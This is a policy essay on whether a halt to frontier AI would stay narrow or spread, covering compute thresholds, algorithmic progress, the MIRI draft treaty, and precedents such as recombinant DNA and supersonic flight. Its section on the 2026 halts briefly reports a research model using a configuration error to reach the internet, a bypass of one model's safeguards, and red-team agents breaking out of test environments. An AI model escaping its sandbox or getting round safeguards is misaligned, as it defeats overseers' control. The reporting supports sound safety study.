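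Concentration and regulation can also reinforce each other. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of sales, while a new competitor can't. If rules allowed a few companies to dominate, and those companies then innovated less, one researcher could reasonably attribute the loss to regulation and another to concentration, so the percentages for each explanation need not add up to 100.

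No study gives a reliable figure for how much of the overall slowdown regulation explains, but the evidence suggests it is probably less than half. Progress became harder in chip-making and theoretical research, where regulators had little influence, and demography alone may account for most of the decline in startups. Regulation probably mattered far more in some industries than in others, and its effect is among the clearest in nuclear power.

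### What spread would cost

If the economy would otherwise grow at a rate *g*, and spread reduces that by *d* for *T* years, the share of income lost at the end is

1 − ((1 + *g* − *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*T*

The table assumes growth of 2 per cent a year and a 30-year halt. The last three columns show the loss multiplied by the probability that a halt would spread precautionary regulation on that scale.

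| Reduction in annual growth | Income lost after 30 years | Expected loss at 5% probability | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 percentage points | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 13.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

In the middle case, a 20 per cent chance of spread gives an expected loss of about 1.7 per cent of income. All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a halt on one technology reduces growth elsewhere, and the table leaves out the growth that more advanced AI would have provided.

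The assumed baseline growth rate hardly affects the estimated loss. American productivity has recently grown by between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent a year, depending on the period. With a baseline of 1.5 per cent, the middle loss is still 8.5 per cent.

The reduction in growth matters much more. Aghion and colleagues estimated that French labour law reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, which is close to the smallest case. Those rules apply to every French firm with 50 or more employees, so even the smallest case would require regulation to spread across most of an economy. The middle case, a reduction of 0.3 points, is more than a third of the reduction that Coffey and colleagues attribute to the entire increase in American federal regulation between 1980 and 2012. Their estimate is probably too high, so an AI halt would probably have to cause regulation equal to an even larger share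 of that increase to have this effect.

Rules have often spread to closely related technologies, but the surveys and the comparison of European and American risks give little evidence that caution rises generally after a single restriction. If each of the argument's four steps has a 70 per cent chance, as in the earlier example, the probability that all four hold is 24 per cent. Someone who thinks spread to unrelated technologies is much less likely than that might choose 5 per cent, which would make the expected loss in the middle case about 0.4 per cent.

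The loss also depends on how long the halt lasts. A ten-year halt that reduced growth by 0.3 points would leave income 2.9 per cent lower at the end. Attitudes and agencies would take time to change, but the table assumes that growth falls in the first year of the halt. If the reduction built up steadily from zero to 0.3 points over 30 years, the loss at the end would be about 4.3 per cent, and it would keep growing if the rules outlasted the halt.

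Even if regulation spread only to technologies linked to AI, it could reduce growth as much as in the middle case. Suppose computing supplies 0.6 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth, an invented figure, and restrictions on ordinary chips and software halved that contribution. Annual growth would then fall by 0.3 percentage points.

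## Whether a halt could stay limited to frontier AI

Lawmakers could write a halt that covered only frontier AI, but keeping it that narrow would be harder. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a computing limit that stops every dangerous model today could miss some in a few years unless governments lowered it.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

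A threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest boundary to apply, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, required companies to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

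A limit on capability would more directly target what people fear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer one, but they rejected it because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

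Testing a model only once it is finished may be too late. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard disk. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

Lawmakers could also ban some kinds of research, such as work on more efficient training methods, which would slow the progress that makes thresholds outdated. But officials would have to judge each project by its content, and many computer science projects could help frontier AI a little.

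Chips are easier to control because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could therefore track AI chips from the factory onwards. But controls could also affect scientists in other fields, who need the same chips.

A long halt would need several of these boundaries at once. Inspectors can't enforce a compute threshold without knowing where the chips are, and the threshold becomes less effective each year if research continues.

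### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that a certain capability takes *C* operations to reach today, and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the same capability takes

*C* × *g*^(−*t*)

The table starts at 10^26 operations and covers ten years. The last column shows the hardware a developer would need, measured in H100s, widely used AI chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025. It assumes Scher and colleagues' chip speed, at which 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

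| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Operations needed after ten years | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10^26 | about 58,000 chips for 20 days |
| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 1,000 chips for 20 days |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^21 | one chip for 20 days |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^18 | one chip for half an hour |

If *g* is 1.5, a government would still only have to watch organisations with about $30 million worth of chips, such as cloud companies and some universities. If *g* is 3, anyone who could afford a new car could train the model. If *g* is 6, a gaming computer could train it in an afternoon, and no plausible inspection system could cover all of those.

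The most common figure in discussions of AI policy is 3, which comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computation needed for a given level of performance in that study halved every 8.4 months, which makes *g* about 2.7. Because the halving time is uncertain, *g* could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.4.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a higher rate of about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra computation adds by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, where the models differ in size but not in training method. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. But each family contains only four models, and the three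 families imply very different rates of about 4, 5 and 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls once someone has reached that level. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^21 less than three years later. A halt would probably slow this progress. Developers can improve a small model by training it on a larger one's answers, and during a halt there would be no new larger models to train on.

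Other evidence suggests that algorithmic efficiency improves more slowly for people with little computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model to see how much each had helped. The improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others would bring the total at small scale to less than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is equivalent to efficiency multiplying by about 1.5 each year.

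They attribute the gap to some improvements helping more as the amount of computation grows. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The experiments used very small models, so the results for frontier models are extrapolations. The small-scale results matter most here because they suggest that the threshold would fall more slowly as it approached the hardware that ordinary people own.

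For a long halt, a rate between 1.5 and 3 therefore seems more likely than 6 or 60, though nobody has measured progress during a halt. Cheaper hardware would add to the problem. Computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and about 1.5-fold according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At those rates, the same budget would buy 14 to 58 times as much computation after ten years, unless the halt also stopped chips from improving.

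### Would monitoring have to keep widening?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett expects enforcement to become more and more intrusive as the cost of training AI falls. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, he suggests that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. He sees no reason for such a system to stay expensive, since the brain runs on about 12 watts. Even if an international ban made chips 11 times as expensive, he thinks a decade of ordinary hardware progress could offset the increase.

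He thinks algorithms are even harder to control, because researchers often improve them through small experiments and share the results online. Stopping that would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. This is the main reason he expects a long halt to need a global police state.

The 10^24 figure is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than that by mid-2025, and none of them could do nearly all human intellectual work. Better methods might still make 10^24 enough. But if the real requirement is a thousand times higher, costs would have to fall for years longer before Barnett's problem arose.

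Peter Barnett supports preserving the option of a halt, but he agrees that a compute threshold would not hold for long by itself. He thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He also expects a late halt to need wider controls than an early one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a company had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to monitor every small cluster of chips that could run it.

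People who worry about spread therefore face a tradeoff. Waiting for stronger evidence of danger makes an unnecessary halt less likely, but it could make a necessary one reach much further into ordinary computing. Peter Barnett has a reason to stress urgency, since his institute wants a halt soon, but the difference between training and running a model is well established.

In reply to the prediction of a police state, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues that algorithms would improve much more slowly during a long halt, because money and talent would move to other industries. He also argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Countries that ignore international rules rarely attract inventors and are better at copying what already exists. For example, India, Pakistan and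 North Korea built nuclear weapons, but he thinks their weapons resemble American and Soviet ones of the 1940s and 1950s.

His reply can completely change the result. Suppose *g* starts at 3 but the pace of progress halves every three years, so that *g* is about 1.7 after three years and 1.3 after six. After ten years, the model that once took 10^26 operations would still take about 1.4 × 10^24. However long the halt lasted, it would never take fewer than about 9 × 10^23. A developer would still need about 500 chips to train the model in 20 days, and inspectors would never need to check gaming computers.

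Gundlach and colleagues' results give Heninger some support. If the largest gains from new algorithms appear only with more computation, a ban on large training runs would remove much of the benefit of inventing them. But inventing them can take little computation. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 used only about 2 × 10^19 operations to train their larger version. That is far below any threshold that governments have proposed, so a halt that allowed small experiments would not have stopped them.

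Secret programmes are another difficulty. Heninger notes that the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and went on developing them. He also accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that anyone can copy a finished system. His examples are better evidence for ordinary regulation lasting about 50 years than for a halt of several centuries. For a halt that long, he thinks persuading each new generation to keep it would matter more than surveillance.

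### What the MIRI draft treaty would restrict

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty designed around the problem of falling thresholds. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, slightly below what some leading open models used in 2025. Developers could train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only with methods from an official list. Smaller training runs would need no permission.

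Companies could retrain existing models with up to 10^23 operations. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Very few individuals own that many, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

The 16-chip limit would not stay safe for long if research continued. If efficiency tripled each year, work that took 16 chips at the start would take only one after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable, so they propose restricting research to keep governments from needing to do it.

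The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train a model across many scattered computers, or to evade the thresholds
- better manufacturing of chips useful for AI
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would divide this work into prohibited research and controlled research, which could continue under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Tracking the 5,000 would resemble existing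 controls on nuclear secrets, while tracking everyone who attends the conferences would be much closer to what Matthew Barnett fears.

The treaty's procedure would make tightening faster than loosening. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately lower a threshold, reduce the permitted number of chips or restrict more research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially only the United States and China, approved it. A proposal to loosen the rules would rarely be that urgent, and either country could block it. In the earlier model of the ratchet, this raises *p*, the chance of tightening, more than *q*, the chance of loosening. The veto also limits tightening, since either country could refuse to make an emergency change permanent.

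Under the draft, people could keep using existing chatbots, and factories could keep making AI chips, although members could cap the number. Researchers could develop AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials and climate modelling. The technical body could allow training runs above the main threshold for uses it considered safe, such as driverless cars.

Some scientists would need that exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, so its developers could have built it without permission. But ESM3, a protein model that an American company released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 operations. Under the treaty, its developers would have needed special permission, which the United States or China could veto, even though they were not trying to build a general-purpose AI.

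The effects on ordinary computing would be wider. Members would need authorisation to sell non-member countries any chip made with manufacturing technology from about 2011 or later, including the processors in phones and many cars. The ban on better chip manufacturing would also affect phones, because factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips and AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say negotiators should refine it to exclude things like spellcheckers.

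Their treaty would therefore heavily restrict linked technologies from the first day, mainly to avoid having to inspect home computers later. It would not require regulators of medicines or power stations to change their standards.

### AI as a tool for other fields

Critics can argue that as AI contributes more to the economy, people who favor technology in general will find it harder to justify halting AI alone. In 1880 electricity was one technology among many, but a country that stopped developing it would also have gone without refrigerators, radio and most modern factories. If AI becomes able to do the work of scientists and engineers, it could likewise become the source of most progress in medicine, energy and other fields.

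The strength of this argument depends on how much growth new frontier AI would add. Suppose the economy would grow by 1.5 per cent a year without it. If new AI would add half a percentage point, a 30-year halt would leave people about 14 per cent poorer than they would otherwise have been. If it would raise growth to 10 per cent, as some models of an economy with human-level AI predict, the halt would leave them about 91 per cent poorer.

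Those losses would be forgone benefits of AI, not the result of regulation spreading to other technologies, but they could make it harder to keep a halt narrow. The more scientists relied on AI, the more often their projects would approach the limits set by the halt, and the more decisions an AI regulator would make about biology or engineering.

Supporters of a narrow halt reply that only a small part of AI research is dangerous, mainly the attempt to build systems that can improve AI on their own. A law could ban that work and leave companies free to build models for biology, mathematics or materials science. The leading companies now devote a lot of money and chips to automating AI research. If they moved them to fields such as medicine, some of those fields might progress faster for a few years than they would without a halt. Companies with a profitable legal business would also have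 less reason to break the rules.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far skills transfer from one subject to another. If a model that trains on biology learns little about AI research, specialised models could be safe and useful. If skills transfer easily, a powerful biology model might be good at AI research too, and the exemption for specialised models would become a loophole. Easy transfer would also mean that a halt held back biology more, because biologists would lose the help of better general-purpose models. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can be extremely useful, but it solved one well-defined problem with excellent data, and most scientific problems are less well defined or have worse data.

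A halt on only some kinds of large model would also be harder to enforce, and could need more intrusive inspections. Inspectors can check a limit on total computation without knowing what a model is for. To allow large models for biology but not for AI research, they would have to examine the data and exercises in every large training run, and companies would argue about borderline cases.

A short halt could also help some scientists in other fields, but a long one would probably leave most of them worse off. Under the MIRI draft, ending frontier training would free many chips, which scientists might be able to rent cheaply. But the draft also bans research into better AI chips. If computation per dollar would otherwise have grown 1.3-fold a year, a scientist with a fixed budget would have missed a 14-fold improvement after ten years.

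### The scope of AI rules in 2025 and 2026

The AI laws adopted so far are much milder than a halt, but they show where lawmakers draw boundaries and whether lawmakers later move them.

| Rule | What it covers | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California and New York | The largest frontier developers | Narrow |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices | Narrowing, at least temporarily |
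| EU bans on particular uses | Uses that lawmakers consider unacceptable | Widening |
| Local data-centre moratoria | Buildings for all kinds of computing | Widening |

California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety plan, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. A hospital or small software company has no duties under either law unless it trains frontier models.

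A fixed threshold can cover more models each year. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, many models soon reach a threshold that only a few reached at first. California's revenue test protects small companies from this. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

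Lawmakers can also face pressure to widen a law because it is narrow. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give people a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed the narrower set of duties, again for the largest developers, so his objection did not lead to a broader law.

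The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI much more broadly, as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. That includes a lot of ordinary software, but the act places few or no requirements on most of it, because the requirements depend mainly on how people use a system. Software that reads medical scans usually counts as high-risk, while a spam filter does not. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the European Commission can change without a new law.

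The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the act concentrated on particular uses of AI. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, when ChatGPT had made such models famous. Critics of a halt predict the opposite order, with rules spreading from frontier models to other uses. European hospitals face strict rules on scan-reading software because lawmakers worried about medical devices, not because a rule for frontier models spread.

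In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The same amendments banned using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators gave companies more time to meet expensive general duties while forbidding specific uses that hardly anyone defends. The delay narrows the law only temporarily, because all the postponed duties will apply by August 2028 unless legislators act again.

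Data-centre moratoria have spread more readily. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply their drinking water. Other American towns and counties have adopted pauses, usually over water, noise or the price of electricity. Such a moratorium directly affects a linked technology, since the same buildings can hold hospital records and online shops as well as AI models.

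Most of these communities were not trying to stop frontier AI, and a company could usually build somewhere else. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would remove that option inside the United States. It would also unite voters who fear superintelligence with voters who fear higher electricity bills, and the second group would have no reason to want an exemption for computers used for medical research.

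## How restrictions have ended and how a halt could be made to end

Even a halt that stayed limited to frontier AI could outlast the reasons for it. Biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA after about seven months, but the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and is only now close to repealing the ban. Bans on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and on editing the genes of future children remain in place. Comparing these four cases helps explain what lets a restriction end.

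### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

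Nobody could enforce this request, but researchers generally followed it. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the moratorium had a date for reconsideration from the start. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits.

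In June 1976, NIH turned these precautions into detailed guidelines for the research it funded. Some members of Congress wanted to go further and introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in the next two years, but Congress passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months and then extended the ban. It lifted the ban in early 1977, after a panel of residents concluded that the work could continue with extra safeguards.

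NIH soon loosened its guidelines. In a maximum-security laboratory, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into gut bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. Other tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not establish itself in people. NIH relaxed the rules in several steps between 1978 and 1982, by which time most experiments needed no special approval. American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982.

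This is one of the best precedents for a restriction that ended because of evidence, but the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. The results were also reassuring, and if the mice had fallen ill, the moratorium might have returned as a law.

The committee that NIH had set up to oversee the work also outlived its original task. In the 1980s it began reviewing plans to put genes into human patients. The FDA reviewed these plans too, and NIH ended the duplicate review only in 2019. Oversight spread to a related technology while the original rules were becoming looser.

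### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom. Test flights over American cities in the 1960s provoked many complaints. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States except with special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to protect people from booms rather than limit speed, but researchers could not say how loud a boom was acceptable. It allowed special flights partly to permit tests showing that a future aircraft's boom didn't reach the ground.

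The FAA could have changed the rule at any time without a new law. Instead it added restrictions in 1978, including one on aircraft whose booms reached the American coast from the sea. In 1990 it proposed take-off and landing noise standards for future supersonic aircraft, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. Few companies pressed for change, because supersonic aircraft burned a lot of fuel and Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, had sold badly.

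The form of the ban probably helped keep demand low. It limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers had less reason to develop a quiet supersonic aircraft. A compute threshold in an AI halt could have the same flaw. It would forbid safe large models along with dangerous ones, so no company could earn money by finding out how to make a large model safe.

The evidence that changed the FAA's position concerns a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising height, so a boom heading downwards bends back up if the aircraft isn't flying too fast. Sound typically moves at about 295 metres a second at cruising height and 340 at sea level. In still air the technique therefore works up to about 1.15 times the speed of sound at cruising height (340/295). NASA had measured the effect in flight tests, and the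 company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025.

President Trump's order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December of that year. The agency missed the deadline and published only a proposal, on 2 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposal would replace the speed limit with a cap of 0.11 pounds per square foot on a sonic boom's pressure at ground level. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the proposed cap.

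The ban on supersonic flight over land remained in force in late October 2026. The FAA hopes to finish the new rule by mid-2027, along with separate take-off and landing noise rules that manufacturers need before they can sell a supersonic airliner, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March that would require the change. The Senate had not yet voted on it in July, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

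Even then, the repeal would be partial. An aircraft using Mach cutoff in still air could fly about a third faster than an ordinary jet, while Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound. NASA is testing another approach with its X-59, whose long nose is meant to soften the boom at Mach 1.4. According to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026), NASA plans to fly the aircraft over selected communities and ask residents what they heard. These flights would still need special permission if the softened boom exceeded the new limit.

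### Two bans that persist

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Barnett describes this moratorium as one that became a treaty, but omits that it collapsed first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing too. The three countries did not agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water until 1963.

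That treaty has no end date, although a member can leave with three months' notice. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, but no country has tested there since. The ban has been easy to keep partly because governments gave up little. Weapons designers moved their work underground, where the United States alone carried out roughly 700 more tests. AI companies would have no similar substitute under a ban on frontier training.

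Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, so that a person's descendants can inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that, of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none clearly permitted them.

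A legislature can make an exception to a restriction, as Britain's did in 2015. Parliament allowed doctors to replace an egg's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with healthy ones from a donor. The change is heritable, although it does not alter the main set of genes. A regulator approves each case, and doctors announced the first eight births in 2025. Parliament was willing to act because particular families who had lost children to mitochondrial disease could ask for the treatment.

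| Restriction | Who could lift it | Evidence that counted | Who gained from lifting it | Could researchers test the harm safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then NIH | Infection tests in mice | Biologists and drug companies | Yes, in sealed laboratories |
| Supersonic flight | The FAA | Pressure readings on the ground | Manufacturers and some travellers | Yes, in remote areas |
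| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Each country for itself | Fallout in food and children's teeth | Very few people | No, since the test causes the harm |
| Germline editing | National legislatures | Lifelong health of edited people, which nobody has yet observed | A small number of families | No, since the first subject is a child |

Governments and scientists loosened the restrictions in the two cases where researchers could test the dangers safely, and mostly kept them in the other two. Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an official who lifts a ban wants evidence to point to if something goes wrong.

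A halt on frontier AI would resemble the recombinant DNA moratorium in that skilled and well-funded people would want to lift it. But the danger of AI is harder to test, as it is with germline editing. Researchers can safely study small models, but those may not behave like the large ones that people fear, and the halt would forbid training large ones.

### The AI halts of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, after a company that worked with the government found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

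The restriction could end quickly because one department had imposed it and could remove it without asking Congress or a court. The commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks, according to the Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Neither side described the technical changes, so the department's reasons for lifting the restriction are harder to judge. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes Anthropic's complaint that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

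The episode also affected a competitor. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and it warned that such oversight should not become the norm. This is a small example of a restriction spreading from one frontier model to others. The restrictions did not affect training at either company.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It stopped more kinds of work in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its closed test environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier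 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

This pause ended after a relevant test, but the company set the test, ran it and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found further weaknesses. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is not clear when all of them restarted.

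These short pauses are weak evidence about a halt of several decades. Nobody lost a career during them, investors had no time to leave, and the people who ordered each pause were still there to end it. OpenAI also had competitors and customers waiting.

Whether a halt lasts for decades depends heavily on how its chance of ending changes in later years. If a halt has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, the chance that it lasts 30 years is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If the chance of ending starts at 10 per cent but shrinks by a tenth every year, because supporters organise and opponents drift away, the halt has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Both halts have the same chance of ending in the first year, so even a much longer record of short pauses could not show which pattern a long halt would follow.

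### Bostrom's three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause partly by how likely each is to become permanent. A delay by a leading developer is the safest on this count because it is self-limiting. Its rivals might agree to wait too if the danger were very clear, but the delay would still be short. He thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

A government moratorium can last longer than a company's own delay because domestic rivals cannot end it by catching up. But unlike a company's delay, a moratorium that exempts national security may shift AI development into the military, where outsiders can see less of it. The moratorium could then look permanent to the public while the state continued the work in secret.

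An international prohibition could prevent that if inspectors had access to military projects, but tight enforcement would also make it the most likely of the three to become permanent. Loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

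The ranking is plausible, and OpenAI's pauses fit it. But the three would fall in the same order if ranked by how little they restrain anyone else. A leader's delay is unlikely to become permanent mainly because it cannot stop a competitor, so people who think any company might cause a catastrophe will find it of little use. The atmospheric test ban is a partial exception to the ranking, since it survived for decades while two nuclear powers stayed outside it.

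Bostrom would prefer to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before full use, when researchers could study the actual system. This would make testing easier, because they would not have to guess from smaller models. But it would also mean building the dangerous system before pausing, which supporters of a long halt want to prevent.

### Sunset clauses and other ways to write in an ending

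A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 60 per cent chance of favouring a halt in a given year. A permanent halt ends only if all three favour repeal, so its chance of surviving that year is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 per cent. A halt that expires that year survives only if all three favour renewal, so its chance is 0.6³, or 22 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because parties usually vote together and the three decisions are therefore not independent.

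Some temporary laws have expired on schedule, while others have been extended or made permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, the Patriot Act gave the US government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two before letting them lapse in 2020. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because its supporters could not pass a renewal.

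Renewing laws that have expiry dates sometimes becomes routine. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, originally for ten years, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. Since 2015, a provision in an annual spending law has stopped the FDA from considering trials of germline editing. A House subcommittee dropped the provision in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks, and Congress has kept renewing it. In Texas, state agencies close unless legislators renew them after a review. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or moved about 50 more, but most have survived.

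These examples aren't a random sample, but they suggest that a sunset clause works best when a law is controversial and each renewal needs its own vote. Legislators tend to renew a provision automatically when it sits inside a larger bill they have to pass. A halt on AI would be easier to end if the law required a separate vote on each renewal.

Published criteria for ending a halt would give legislators a basis for their votes other than fear. The FAA's proposed pressure limit is clear because anyone with the right instruments can check it, but no comparable number exists for the danger of an AI system. A law could instead require several kinds of evidence, such as outside teams repeatedly trying and failing to make a model evade its controls. It could also state who decides whether the evidence is sufficient, since companies and regulators could otherwise argue indefinitely about whether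 the criteria had been met.

A law is also easier to end when its stated purpose is narrow. Because the FAA had said in 1973 that it wanted to stop sonic booms, it could argue in 2026 that a ban on supersonic speed was no longer necessary. If legislators said that an AI halt was meant to prevent loss of human control over AI, solving that problem would remove the reason for the halt. If they also listed protecting jobs and saving electricity as purposes, the halt's defenders could cite those to keep it in place.

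It is less clear whether legislators should create a separate regulator. An agency with power only over frontier AI could not easily apply its habits to medicines or aircraft. But its staff would lose their jobs if the halt ended, which would give them a reason to prolong it. NIH, by contrast, had good reasons to relax its own rules because it funded biology as well as restricting it. Legislators could reduce the staff's conflict of interest by borrowing them from other agencies and guaranteeing them a post to return to.

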